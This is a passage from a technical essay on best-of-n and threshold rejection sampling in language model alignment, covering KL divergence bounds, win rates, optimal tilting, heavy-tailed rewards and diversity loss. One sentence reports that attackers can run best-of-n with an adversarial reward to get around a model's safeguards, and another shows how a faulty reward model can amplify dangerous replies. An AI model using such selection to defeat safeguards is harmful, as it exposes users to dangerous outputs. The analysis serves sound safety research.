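| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.69 | 1.17 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.69 | 2.30 |

The formula can overestimate the true divergence but never underestimate it, because it measures how far best-of-n moves the points on the stick, including movement within the stretch that belongs to a single output. Under best-of-2, a point at 0.89 is more likely to win than a point at 0.51, but both points return the same blotting reply. The true divergence leaves out this movement because it doesn't affect which reply is returned.

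Beirami and colleagues' proof compares the two quantities for each output separately and assumes finitely many possible outputs, no two with the same score. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved the same bound without these assumptions. His proof uses the data processing inequality, a standard result that passing two distributions through the same operation can't increase the divergence between them. The operation here turns a point on the stick into an output. Mroueh also showed that the formula is exact if every output has its own score and the scores are continuously distributed. More recent theory papers, such as *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026), cite the formula as an inequality.

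The size of the error depends on how likely individual outputs are. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is at most

2n(n − 1) Σ p(y)²,

where p(y) is the base probability of output y. The sum is no larger than the probability of the single likeliest output, δ, so the formula is accurate whenever n²δ is far below 1. For n = 100, δ has to be far below one in ten thousand. Replies several paragraphs long usually meet this condition easily, but one-word answers don't.

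The condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. With 100 equally likely outputs and n = 10, the bound allows an error of up to 1.8 nats, but the actual error is less than 0.001. In Beirami and colleagues' calculations for equally likely outputs, the formula stays accurate until n approaches the number of outputs.

At the other extreme, n is much larger than 1/ε, where ε is the base probability of the highest-scoring output. Best-of-n then almost always returns that output, and the true divergence levels off at ln(1/ε). The formula's value keeps rising with n, so its error grows roughly as ln(nε).

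Between the two extremes, the true divergence can level off and then rise again. One of Beirami and colleagues' examples has five outputs. The best has a probability of one in ten thousand, and the other four are equally likely. At n = 100, the filter nearly always returns the second-best output, and the divergence is about 1.4 nats, while the formula gives 3.6. The divergence rises again at around n = 10,000, when the filter starts to return the best output.

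Researchers often plot reward or win rate against divergence to see how much a method gains for a given change to the model. Papers that used the formula may have overstated best-of-n's divergence, so its true gain for a given divergence is at least as large as the published one. The correction can matter when comparing best-of-n with a trained model whose divergence was measured directly, especially on prompts with short answers.

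### Estimating the true divergence

The exact divergence depends on the ranks and probabilities of all possible outputs, which nobody can list for a real model. Beirami and colleagues' estimator needs only n and the base probability ε of the output that the filter returned, which the language model supplies. Let s = 1 − (1 − ε)^n, the probability that n draws include that output at least once. The estimate is

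s ln(s/ε) + (1 − s) ( ln n + (n − 1) ln(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n ).

This expression treats the returned output as the highest-scoring one. The first term gives that output a single density ratio, s/ε, and so ignores any movement of probability within the output's part of the stick. The second term applies the earlier integral to all lower-scoring outputs.

For best-of-10 in the shirt example, the estimate is 1.38 nats when the filter returns the detailed reply and 0.89 when it returns the blotting reply. The average estimate, weighted by how often each reply appears, is 1.21 nats. The true value is 1.17, and the formula gives 1.40.

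The estimate never exceeds the formula's value. If the returned output is the highest-scoring one, the estimate is also a proven upper bound on the true divergence. In general the filter might return a different output, and for that case Beirami and colleagues only conjecture that the average estimate is an upper bound. They found no counterexample in tens of thousands of random trials. The estimate can vary a lot between runs when a rare, high-scoring output turns up in only some of them, so it is better to average it over many runs.

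They tested the estimator on Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google, with four prompts from Alpaca, a public dataset of instructions. The prompts asked for the capital of France, three tips for staying healthy, the function of a computer motherboard, and a sentence about rain rewritten as a yes/no question. In the first tests, the reward was the base model's log-probability for the reply. On prompts with predictable answers, such as the one about France, the formula was already loose at about n = 20, while the estimator stayed close to a tighter upper bound. Rewarding shorter replies gave similar results.

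The formula fails at small n for short factual answers because many of the samples are identical. Suppose a model answers a question with the same sentence 80% of the time and that sentence also scores highest. The divergence can't exceed ln(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats, for any n, but the formula already gives 0.43 at n = 3.

The test is only an illustration. Beirami and colleagues chose the four prompts by hand, and the first reward is highest for the replies the model was already most likely to give, which is the worst case for the formula. With a reward model that gives unusual replies higher scores, the formula would stay accurate up to larger values of n.

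A softer version of best-of-n chooses among the n draws at random but favours higher scores. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) gives an upper bound on this version's divergence that developers can estimate from samples. The paper checks the bound against exact values in an example with few enough outputs to calculate them.

### The win rate

To find the win rate of best-of-n, draw n + 1 outputs from the base model, then choose one at random as the opponent and give the other n to the filter. All n + 1 draws come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the highest. If there are no ties, the filter loses only when the opponent is the highest, which happens with probability 1/(n + 1). The win rate is therefore

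n/(n + 1).

That is 0.67 for n = 2, 0.80 for n = 4, 0.91 for n = 10 and 0.99 for n = 100.

Ties cannot raise the filter's expected score above n/(n + 1). Suppose k of the n + 1 draws share the top score, with k at least 2. The opponent is one of them with probability k/(n + 1), in which case the two tie and the filter gets half a win. Otherwise the filter wins. Its expected score is therefore 1 − k/(2(n + 1)), which equals n/(n + 1) when k is 2 and is lower when k is larger. Beirami and colleagues prove the same upper bound in a different way.

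In the shirt example with n = 2, the win rate falls short of 2/3 only when all three draws give the same reply, which has probability 0.1. The win rate is then 1/2, so the overall figure is 2/3 − 0.1 × 1/6 = 0.65, the same as in the first section.

With a finite set of outputs, the win rate approaches 1 − ε/2 rather than 1 as n grows, because the base model still produces the best output with probability ε, and the result is then a tie. The limit is 0.75 with two equally likely outputs and 0.95 for the shirt. The approximation n/(n + 1) is accurate when nδ is far below 1, which is easier to satisfy than the condition for the divergence.

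The n/(n + 1) formula holds whether the reward model is good or useless. If the reward model scored replies at random, best-of-100 would still have a win rate of about 0.99 by those scores, but people would see no improvement.

### Other measures of distance

Mroueh's proof works for a whole family of divergences, because they all obey the data processing inequality. For each one, the largest possible value comes from the density n u^(n−1). Three of the resulting bounds are:

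| n | Total variation | Chi-squared | KL of the base model from best-of-n (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 1.29 | 1.61 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 4.26 | 6.70 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 49.3 | 94.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 499 | 992 |

Total variation is the largest change in the probability of any set of outputs. Best-of-2 can change that probability by at most 25 percentage points. The shirt example reaches this limit, because the combined probability of the hot-water and salt replies falls from 0.50 to 0.25. At n = 100 the bound is 0.95, which rules out very little.

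Chi-squared divergence is the average squared difference between the density ratio and 1, taken over base-model outputs. For best-of-n, it is at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), or roughly n/2 when n is large. Chi-squared divergence grows far faster than KL because squaring gives the highest density ratios much more weight than the logarithm does.

The last column reverses the direction of KL. It averages over the outputs that the base model produces, instead of those that the filter returns. Under the base model the average of ln u is −1, so the average of −ln( n u^(n−1) ) is

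n − 1 − ln n.

Mroueh calls KL(base ‖ best-of-n) the "forward KL". But if a developer trains the base model to imitate best-of-n, this is the reverse KL at the start of training, and the forward KL starts at no more than ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The reversed divergence grows almost in proportion to n because the base model often produces mediocre outputs, and best-of-n makes these extremely unlikely. At n = 100, an output at the median rank becomes about 6 × 10²⁷ times less likely. This barely affects ordinary KL, because the filter almost never returns such an output. With two equally likely outputs and n = 100, ordinary KL has levelled off at 0.69 nats, while the reversed KL is 34 nats and still rising with n. A small KL divergence therefore means that the returned outputs were reasonably likely under the base model, but not that most of the base model's outputs are still likely after filtering,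 so the loss of variety has to be measured separately.

Unlike for threshold rejection, the reversed divergence for best-of-n is finite at every n, because best-of-n never completely rules out an output.

### A ceiling that holds for every prompt

Best-of-n can only return an output that it has drawn. If a kind of output has base probability q, the chance that it appears among n draws is 1 − (1 − q)^n, which is at most nq. No reward model can make best-of-n return it more often than that. The divergence is therefore at most ln n for every prompt, and Mroueh proves a tighter bound of ln n − (n − 1)/n.

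A developer who uses best-of-n can therefore limit in advance how much the model changes on every prompt, without knowing anything about the scores. This isn't possible with a fixed reward threshold that has no cap.

This gives less protection when the problem is more common in the base model. Suppose a faulty reward model gives its highest scores to a dangerous kind of reply. If the base model produces such replies once in a million times, best-of-100 returns them at most once in ten thousand. If the base model produces them 5% of the time, best-of-100 can return them 99.4% of the time, even though the divergence is at most 3.62 nats. Beirami and colleagues note that attackers can use best-of-n with an adversarial reward to get around a model's safeguards.

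The ceiling also applies only when the filter selects once per output. Blockwise best-of-n repeatedly draws n candidates for the next few tokens, keeps the best and continues from there, using a reward model that can score unfinished text. Beirami and colleagues show that the ceiling on divergence is then the usual formula multiplied by the average number of blocks. For n = 4, the ceiling is 0.64 nats when selecting among whole outputs and 6.4 nats when selecting at each of ten blocks. Training a model to imitate best-of-n and then applying best-of-n to the new model's outputs also raises the ceiling, because the two rounds are equivalent to one round with n² draws if the imitation is perfect.

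## Reward gained for a given divergence or number of samples

Best-of-10 diverges from the base model by about 1.40 nats and wins about 91% of comparisons with it. To judge how good that win rate is, we need to know the highest one any filter could reach at the same divergence.

### The highest win rate for a given divergence

If there are no ties, an output at reward rank u beats a fresh base-model output with probability u, so a filter's win rate is the average rank of the outputs it returns. The density of those ranks, g(u), is also the density ratio. The problem is to maximize the average rank at a fixed KL divergence.

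The solution is exponential tilting, with the rank in place of the score:

h(u) = e^(cu) / Z, where Z = (e^c − 1)/c.

The constant c sets the strength of selection. To see why no other filter does better, take any g with the same divergence as h. Since ln h(u) = cu − ln Z,

KL(g ‖ h) = KL(g ‖ base) − c × (win rate of g) + ln Z.

The left side is never negative, so the win rate of g is at most (KL + ln Z)/c. Only h reaches that limit, because only h has zero divergence from itself. Integrating gives its win rate and divergence:

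win rate = 1/(1 − e^(−c)) − 1/c,

KL = c × win rate − ln Z.

At c = 11.05, for example, the divergence is 1.403 nats and the win rate is 90.95%.

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, proved this result for continuous scores without ties. Beirami and colleagues show that when there are ties, the win rate is the average of each output's midpoint on the stick, halfway between F₋ and F. In the shirt example the midpoints are 0.1, 0.35, 0.7 and 0.95, and their average under best-of-2 is 0.65, as before. Ties can't raise the ceiling on the win rate for a given divergence, because spreading each output's probability evenly along its stretch gives a filter without ties that has the same divergence and the same win rate.

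Ranks have the same distribution on every prompt, so the best policy uses the same c everywhere. A fixed score threshold selects harder on some prompts than on others, which lowers the average win rate for a given average divergence. In the earlier example, where the two prompts had acceptance rates of one half and one in a thousand, the fixed threshold's average win rate is 87.5%. Accepting the same share of outputs on both prompts, about 2.2%, would give a win rate of 98.9% for the same average divergence. The comparisons below therefore assume a threshold set at a quantile of each prompt's scores.

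### Best-of-n is almost optimal, and threshold rejection is not

Each row of this table gives all three filters the same divergence, the one that best-of-n has when there are no ties.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Highest possible win rate | Best-of-n | Threshold rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 | 67.59% | 66.67% | 58.78% |
| 4 | 0.636 | 80.40% | 80.00% | 73.54% |
| 10 | 1.403 | 90.95% | 90.91% | 87.70% |
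| 100 | 3.615 | 99.01% | 99.01% | 98.65% |

Gui and colleagues found that the gap between best-of-n and the optimum is largest at n = 2, where it is less than one percentage point. As n increases, the gap shrinks roughly as 1/(2n³).

Best-of-n comes so close to the optimum because its density, n u^(n−1), is nearly exponential near the top of the ranking, where nearly all the outputs it returns come from. There, ln u is close to −(1 − u), so u^(n−1) is close to e^(−(n−1)(1−u)). The two filters differ more lower down. At 1.403 nats, the optimum makes the median output 23 times rarer, while best-of-10 makes it 51 times rarer. Neither filter returns such outputs often enough for the difference to affect the win rate much.

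A developer who knew every output's rank could reach the optimum exactly by using rejection sampling as statisticians define it, accepting an output of rank u with probability e^(−c(1−u)). At 1.403 nats, this takes 11 draws on average, one more than best-of-10, and raises the average rank by 0.04 percentage points, which seems too little to justify the effort.

Threshold rejection does worse than best-of-n at the same divergence because it raises the probability of every passing output by the same factor, whether the output barely passes or is the best one. If it accepts a fraction w of outputs, its win rate is 1 − w/2, since a passing output beats every failing one and wins half its comparisons with other passing ones on average. To match best-of-10's divergence, it has to accept 24.6% of outputs, and it then loses 12.3% of comparisons, compared with 9.1% for best-of-10.

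The ratio between those loss rates settles down as selection gets stronger. Write D for the divergence. When c is large, the optimum loses about 1/c of comparisons and D is about ln c − 1, so the loss rate is about e^(−(D+1)). Best-of-n loses 1/(n + 1) of comparisons and D is about ln n − 1, which leads to the same expression. Threshold rejection loses w/2, and D is exactly ln(1/w), so its loss rate is e^(−D)/2. Dividing one by the other gives

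(e^(−D)/2) / e^(−(D+1)) = e/2 ≈ 1.36.

At large divergences, threshold rejection loses about 36% more often than best-of-n. The ratio of their loss rates is already 1.24 at n = 2 and 1.35 at n = 10.

These comparisons all use KL divergence to measure how far a method changes the model's outputs, but it can miss changes that readers would notice. In experiments with models trained by several methods, Gui and colleagues found large differences in reply length that the estimated divergence didn't reflect.

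### Average scores instead of win rates

The near-optimality result is about win rate, which uses only the order of the scores. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, studied the average score instead. By the same argument as before, the filter with the highest average score at a given divergence is exponential tilting by the score itself. They also showed that if a filter stays within the same divergence limit and its average score is ε below the optimum, its distribution is at most αε nats from the optimal one, where α is the strength of the tilt. So to prove that best-of-n is close to the optimal distribution, it is enough to show that its average score is nearly optimal.

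They proved this for a much simplified language model that draws each of m tokens independently from the same distribution. The score is a sum of bounded scores for the individual tokens, and the number of samples grows exponentially with length, as n = e^(mδ), where δ is the divergence allowed per token. As m grows, the divergence of best-of-n from the optimal distribution, divided by m, goes to zero.

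Dividing by the length m means that the total divergence between the two could still grow, as long as it grows more slowly than m. The number of samples needed also becomes a problem as replies get longer. At 0.05 nats per token, a reply of 100 tokens needs about 148 samples, and one of 400 tokens needs nearly half a billion.

The optimal distribution keeps the tokens independent in this model, but best-of-n doesn't. In one of the paper's examples, with two-token outputs, best-of-2 returns the highest-scoring token in both positions 7.8% of the time, compared with 11.2% if the positions were independent. So the two distributions differ in their details even where the theorem applies.

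Yang and colleagues also tested best-of-n on random base models with random scores. With more than 1,000 possible outputs, the divergence of best-of-n from the optimum did not exceed 0.01 nats for any n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outputs, it stayed below 0.5 nats. For practical values of n, I would trust these trials more than the theorem, although random scores may not resemble a real reward model's.

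*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* extends the theorem to models in which each token depends on the few before it. The score must still be a sum of local scores, which doesn't describe a reward model that judges a reply as a whole. The paper also works out when best-of-n and the optimum are identical. Without ties, this happens only if

score = b + a ln(rank),

for some constant b and positive constant a. Tilting such a score by the right amount gives a density proportional to u^(n−1), which is best-of-n. Put another way, best-of-n gets the highest possible average logarithm of the rank for its divergence. The logarithm treats a fall from rank 0.02 to 0.01 as just as bad as a fall from 1 to 0.5, so this is an aim that penalises very poor outputs heavily.

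Mroueh bounds the divergence between best-of-n and the optimum at finite n for any bounded score, with no assumptions about tokens. But the bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with the strength of the tilt. If the score is the rank, the bound at n = 10 is trillions of nats, which is too large to guarantee anything.

### Scores with rare, huge values

Suppose that one output in a thousand scores 1,000 and every other output's score equals its rank, between 0 and 1. The base model's average score is 1.5. Best-of-2 roughly doubles the share of outputs that score 1,000, which raises the average to 2.7 with a divergence of 0.19 nats from the base model. At the same divergence, a filter that favored only those outputs could raise their share from 0.1% to 6% and the average score to about 60. Its win rate against the base model would be 53%, compared with 67% for best-of-2.

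Best-of-n caps the density ratio at n, which is a serious disadvantage if the huge scores are accurate but an advantage if they are mistakes.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a distribution can have an arbitrarily high average score and a divergence arbitrarily close to zero if the scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that high scores become rarer more slowly than any exponential. They construct such a distribution by raising the probability of scoring above some huge value t to k/t. This raises the average score by about k, but as t grows, the change affects so few outputs that the divergence approaches zero. With light-tailed scores, a small divergence allows only a small gain.

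Tests of several reward models found little sign of heavy tails. The scores that one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 outputs from Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal. The tests also included a search for token sequences with unusually high scores. Returning the best one 1% of the time would have produced a divergence of 13.35 nats from the original model and raised the average score by only about 0.02. In the experiments of *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), however, the relation between reward and divergence became unstable once rewards were heavy-tailed.

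Normal scores are therefore a reasonable test case for the average score. Mroueh proved that if the tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, no method can raise the average score by more than σ√(2 KL), where σ measures the spread of the scores. With exactly normal scores, exponential tilting reaches this limit. At 1.403 nats, it raises the average by 1.67 standard deviations, best-of-10 by 1.54 and threshold rejection by 1.28. The methods rank in the same order as for win rate, but best-of-10's gap from the optimum, which was negligible there, is 8% here.

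If people only compare pairs of replies, their choices fix the order of the scores but not the gaps between them, as Gui and colleagues point out, so the average score may not mean much. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, also prefer the win rate because nobody observes the "true" numerical reward. Win rate is the wrong measure when scores have an absolute scale, such as money earned or the number of tests a program passes, because it counts narrow and enormous wins equally.

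### Counting draws instead of nats

Threshold rejection looks much better if the cost is computing time. It has the same win rate as best-of-n when w/2 = 1/(n + 1), so its average number of draws is

1/w = (n + 1)/2,

which is about half of n.

| Win rate | Draws, best-of-n | Mean draws, threshold | KL, best-of-n | KL, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66.7% | 2 | 1.5 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| 80% | 4 | 2.5 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
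| 95% | 19 | 10 | 2.00 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 99 | 50 | 3.61 | 3.91 |

The price of saving draws is extra divergence,

ln((n + 1)/2) − ln n + (n − 1)/n,

which rises with n but never exceeds 1 − ln 2, or 0.307 nats.

If both filters take ten draws on average, threshold rejection beats a single unfiltered output 95% of the time and best-of-10 does 91% of the time. If scores are normally distributed, threshold rejection raises the average score by 1.75 standard deviations and best-of-10 by 1.54. Best-of-n needs about 16 draws to match the threshold's average score. No stopping rule gives a higher average score or rank than a threshold for the same average number of draws. This follows from Weitzman's result about searching through boxes, which applies to ranks as well as scores.

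This assumes that the developer knows where to put the threshold on each prompt, and estimating a quantile takes draws too. The saving is also only an average, and with w = 0.1, threshold rejection needs more than 19 draws about 13.5% of the time.

Beirami and colleagues also conclude that best-of-n gives a better trade-off between reward and divergence, but that threshold rejection sampling raises reward more for a given compute budget. They suggest that some combination of the two methods might do well on both measures.

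### An example with three outputs

Real outputs are not infinitely finely divided, so Beirami and colleagues also compare the filters on a model with only three outputs, whose probabilities from worst to best are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. By their definition, the midpoints are 0.15, 0.6 and 0.95. (The paper prints 0.3 and 0.75 for the first two, which doesn't match the definition, so the figures here are recalculated.)

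| Filter | Worst | Middle | Best | KL (nats) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.100 | 0 | 50.0% |
| Best-of-3 | 0.027 | 0.702 | 0.271 | 0.315 | 68.3% |
| Optimal tilting | 0.062 | 0.599 | 0.339 | 0.315 | 69.1% |
| Threshold above the worst | 0 | 0.857 | 0.143 | 0.357 | 65.0% |

Best-of-3 has a higher win rate and a lower divergence than the threshold, but it takes three draws instead of an average of 1.43. Beirami and colleagues stress that best-of-n and the optimum have very similar trade-offs even though their distributions can differ greatly. Here the optimum returns the worst output more than twice as often as best-of-3 does, but makes up for it by returning the best output more often.

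They also conjecture that, on any model, best-of-n's win rate at a given divergence is at most the value on the curve for best-of-n without ties. The example is consistent with this, since best-of-3 reaches a win rate of 68.3% at 0.315 nats, where the curve gives about 71%.

### Removing a bad 5%

Suppose that 5% of the base model's outputs are dangerous and that the reward model ranks all of them at the bottom. A threshold just above their scores accepts the other 95%, so it removes every dangerous output with a divergence from the base model of ln(1/0.95), or 0.051 nats. Best-of-n still returns a dangerous output with probability 0.05^n.

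| Filter | Dangerous outputs left | KL (nats) | Win rate | Mean draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 5% | 0 | 0.051 | 52.5% | 1.05 |
| The same, capped at two draws | 0.25% | 0.042 | 52.4% | 1.05 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.25% | 0.193 | 66.7% | 2 |
| Optimal tilting for win rate | 1.4% | 0.193 | 67.6% | 2.5 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.0006% | 0.636 | 80.0% | 4 |

Best-of-2 has nearly four times the threshold's divergence from the original model, and one in 400 of its outputs is still dangerous. Best-of-4 lowers that to about one in 160,000, but its divergence is more than twelve times the threshold's. Of the five filters, the one with the highest win rate for its divergence is the worst at removing dangerous outputs.

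Best-of-2's divergence has two parts. Moving probability from dangerous outputs to safe ones, until 0.25% are dangerous, accounts for 0.041 nats. The other 0.152 nats come from shifting probability toward higher-reward outputs within each group, almost entirely among the safe ones. This second shift is unnecessary if the aim is only to remove the bad tail, but it provides most of the gain in win rate, because removing the worst 5% of outputs raises the average rank only from 0.5 to 0.525.

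Both orderings are correct because they rank the filters by different aims. Win rate counts every step up the ranking equally, whether it replaces a dangerous reply with a dull one or a good reply with a slightly better one. The safety aim counts only whether a reply clears a threshold. Exponential tilting of the rank is the best filter for win rate, and threshold rejection is the best for safety. Best-of-n is nearly optimal for win rate, but it makes the lowest ranks much rarer than the tilted optimum does, as its link with the logarithm of the rank would suggest.

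A developer who cares about both win rate and avoiding dangerous outputs has to decide how bad a dangerous output is. At a divergence of 0.193 nats, a stricter threshold would remove every dangerous output and have a win rate of 58.8%. Best-of-2 has a win rate 7.9 percentage points higher, but returns a dangerous output 0.25% of the time. The threshold is the better choice if one dangerous output does more than about 32 times (0.079/0.0025) as much harm as replacing the best-ranked reply with the worst-ranked one, measured by win rate. For best-of-4 and a threshold with the same divergence, the break-even figure is over 10,000, because best-of-4 returns so few dangerous outputs.

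Those figures depend on dangerous outputs being rare. If half of the outputs for a prompt are dangerous, a threshold still removes them all, with a divergence of 0.69 nats. Best-of-4 has almost the same divergence, 0.64 nats, but returns a dangerous output one time in sixteen.

A developer could also combine the filters by drawing until two outputs pass the 5% threshold and returning the higher-scoring one. Their divergences add up to 0.244 nats, and the combined filter takes 2.1 draws on average. It never returns a dangerous output, and its win rate is 68.3%, slightly above best-of-2 alone.

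## What each filter costs in diversity

Win rates and average scores describe individual replies. When a thousand people send the same prompt, it also matters how much the replies they receive differ from one another. Diversity has at least three meanings, and how much a filter reduces it depends on which one is used.

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over outputs. Range is the set of outputs that users might still see. Faithfulness means keeping the base model's proportions among the outputs that remain. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. If it gives ten replies equally often, its entropy is high and its range is wide, but it isn't faithful to a base model that gave one of those replies 90% of the time.

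### Five dinners

Suppose people ask what to cook for a guest with a nut allergy, and the base model has five possible replies. Only the last is unacceptable.

| Reply | Score | Base model | Threshold at 0.5 | Best-of-4 | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato pasta | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.444 | 0.062 | 0.00002 |
| Roast chicken | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.278 | 0.254 | 0.010 |
| Lentil curry | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.167 | 0.340 | 0.175 |
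| Mushroom risotto | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.111 | 0.344 | 0.815 |
| Walnut pesto | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.0001 | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Entropy (nats) | | 1.46 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 0.52 |
| KL divergence (nats) | | 0 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 1.70 |
| Win rate | | 50% | 55% | 78% | 92% |

The outputs of the threshold filter and best-of-4 have the same entropy to two decimal places, but the mix of dinners is very different. The threshold filter preserves the base model's four-to-one ratio of pasta to risotto, while best-of-4 produces risotto five and a half times as often as pasta. Best-of-4 moves the model's output distribution by 0.59 nats, of which about 0.10 comes from nearly eliminating the walnut pesto and 0.49 from changing the relative frequencies of the four safe dishes.

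More elaborate measures can miss the rearrangement too. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (2026) groups outputs into clusters by meaning, calculates the entropy of the clusters' shares, and divides by the logarithm of the number of clusters. The result rises when outputs cover more clusters and when they cover them more evenly. If each dish is a cluster, the base model scores 0.91 and both filters score 0.78. Entropy depends on the sizes of the shares, not on which dish has which share, so only a comparison with the base model can reveal the rearrangement.

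Best-of-n never rules out a reply entirely, as the threshold does, but it can make some replies too rare to matter in practice. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that best-of-n can return only what the base model can produce, though it can still change the shape and concentration of the distribution. Under best-of-16, for example, tomato pasta appears about once in 65,000 replies. Counting the different safe dishes in 20 replies is therefore a more practical measure of range than checking which dishes remain possible. The average is 3.8 for the base model, 3.9 for the threshold, 3.7 for best-of-4 and 2.2 for best-of-16.

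The walnut pesto is deliberately left out of that count. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) argues that only diversity among correct outputs matters, and *Creative Priming* (2026) likewise discards replies below its quality and originality thresholds before measuring how varied the rest are. By that standard, the threshold at 0.5 removes no diversity. The base model's safe replies alone already have an entropy of 1.26 nats, so the 0.20 nats that the filter removes come entirely from the pesto.

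Whether faithfulness is worthwhile depends on what the base model's proportions mean. Beirami and colleagues want a small divergence because it implies that the model has largely kept its capabilities. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, make faithfulness an explicit aim for reasoning models. Their target distribution removes wrong answers and preserves the relative probabilities of the correct ones. But if the base model suggests pasta 40% of the time, that may only reflect how many pasta recipes were in the training data. In that case, a filter that suggests the four dishes more evenly does no harm.

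### Why equal entropy can hide a large change

Write H for entropy, p for the base model and q for the filtered distribution. Expanding the definitions gives the entropy that a filter removes:

H(p) − H(q) = KL(q ‖ p) + (average of ln p(y) under q − average of ln p(y) under p).

The bracketed term is positive if the filter favours outputs that were already likely, and negative if it favours rare ones. The threshold at 0.5 removes an unlikely dish, so its entropy loss is 0.11 + 0.09, or 0.20 nats. Best-of-4 shifts probability from the most common dish to rarer ones, so its loss is 0.59 − 0.39, also 0.20 nats. The two losses are equal by coincidence, but the kind of cancellation seen in best-of-4 is common when the best replies are unusual.

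Selection can even raise entropy. If the base model gives a stock reply 90% of the time and a better one 10% of the time, best-of-4 returns the better one 34% of the time, and entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.64 nats. As n grows further, the better reply becomes nearly certain, and entropy falls again.

### When a threshold stops preserving diversity

Threshold rejection has a reputation for preserving diversity because it keeps the relative probabilities of acceptable outputs the same. That reputation is fair when w is high. A threshold that removes only the worst 5% of outputs, as in the earlier tail example, makes each remaining output about 5% more likely, and few users would notice the change.

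With a strict threshold, the ratios still hold, but between far fewer outputs. Raising the bar to 0.75 in the dinner example leaves only lentil curry, at 0.6, and mushroom risotto, at 0.4. Best-of-8 has the same win rate to within a hundredth of a percentage point, so the two are easy to compare:

| Filter | Win rate | Entropy (nats) | KL (nats) | Roast chicken | Mean draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
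| Threshold at 0.75 | 87.5% | 0.67 | 1.39 | 0 | 4 |
| Best-of-8 | 87.5% | 0.93 | 1.14 | 9.6% | 8 |

In this example, best-of-n keeps more entropy and a wider range of outputs, and stays closer to the original model. But threshold sampling takes half as many draws and keeps curry and risotto in their original ratio of three to two. At a threshold of 0.85, the model would recommend risotto to every user.

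The same thing happens whenever the base model's outputs are all equally likely. Then ln p(y) is a constant, the bracketed term is zero, and the entropy lost equals the KL divergence. At the same win rate, the threshold always has the higher divergence, so it also loses more entropy.

If a model has 1,000 equally likely replies, all with different scores, a threshold with a 95% win rate accepts the top 10%, leaving 100 equally likely replies. Best-of-19 has the same win rate, and its entropy is that of about 136 equally likely replies. This "effective number" is the exponential of the entropy. *Creative Priming* uses a refinement, the Vendi score, which counts similar replies as less than fully distinct. The difference between the filters is modest, since the threshold's divergence exceeds best-of-n's by at most 0.307 nats at a given win rate. In this uniform case, the threshold's effective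 number of replies is therefore at least 73% of best-of-n's.

If both filters instead take ten draws on average, the threshold still leaves 100 replies, while best-of-10 leaves an effective 246. The threshold has the higher win rate in that comparison, so part of its loss in variety comes in exchange for better scores.

A real model's outputs are never equally likely, and a threshold reduces diversity most when high scores go to outputs that were already common. *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018), an early study of text generators, used such a score. It generated sentences, calculated each one's likelihood under the generator itself, and accepted those above a threshold. The study used the threshold to trade diversity for quality, and noted that at the highest setting the method would always return the single most likely sentence. It hypothesized that the method would still give a better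 tradeoff than lowering the sampling temperature, because filtering isn't biased towards sentences whose opening words are predictable.

Using more computing power to draw more replies reduces diversity with best-of-n but not with a fixed threshold. In the dinner example, raising n from 16 to 64 increases the share of risotto from 81% to 99.9%, and the share approaches 100% as n grows further. With a fixed threshold, more draws only get the developer an acceptable reply sooner or more reliably. The distribution of accepted replies changes only if someone changes the threshold. A developer who raises n to improve quality therefore also reduces variety, even without deciding to.

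### When the score favours a style

The five dinners differ in content, and the reward model ranks them by content. Real reward models' scores also depend on features such as length and formatting, so filtering by score selects for those features too.

Suppose that half of the base model's replies are bulleted lists, and that lists become more common towards the top of the ranking, from 30% of replies at the very bottom to 70% at the very top. At rank u the share is 0.3 + 0.4u. Averaging over the returned outputs gives

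share of lists after filtering = 0.3 + 0.4 × win rate,

because without ties the win rate is the average rank. A threshold that discards the worst tenth of replies raises the share of lists from 50% to 52%. Best-of-16 raises it to 68%, and so does a threshold that accepts only the top tenth. When the link between style and rank is a straight line, two filters with the same win rate favour the style equally, and choosing a threshold over best-of-n gives no protection.

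The two filters differ when a feature is concentrated at the very top of the reward ranking. Suppose 1% of replies steer the answer towards one topic, and they fill the top 1% of the ranking. Best-of-64 returns one of them 47% of the time. A threshold with the same win rate accepts the top 3.1% of replies, so about a third of its outputs steer towards that topic. A threshold that accepts the top 90% raises their share only from 1% to 1.1%.

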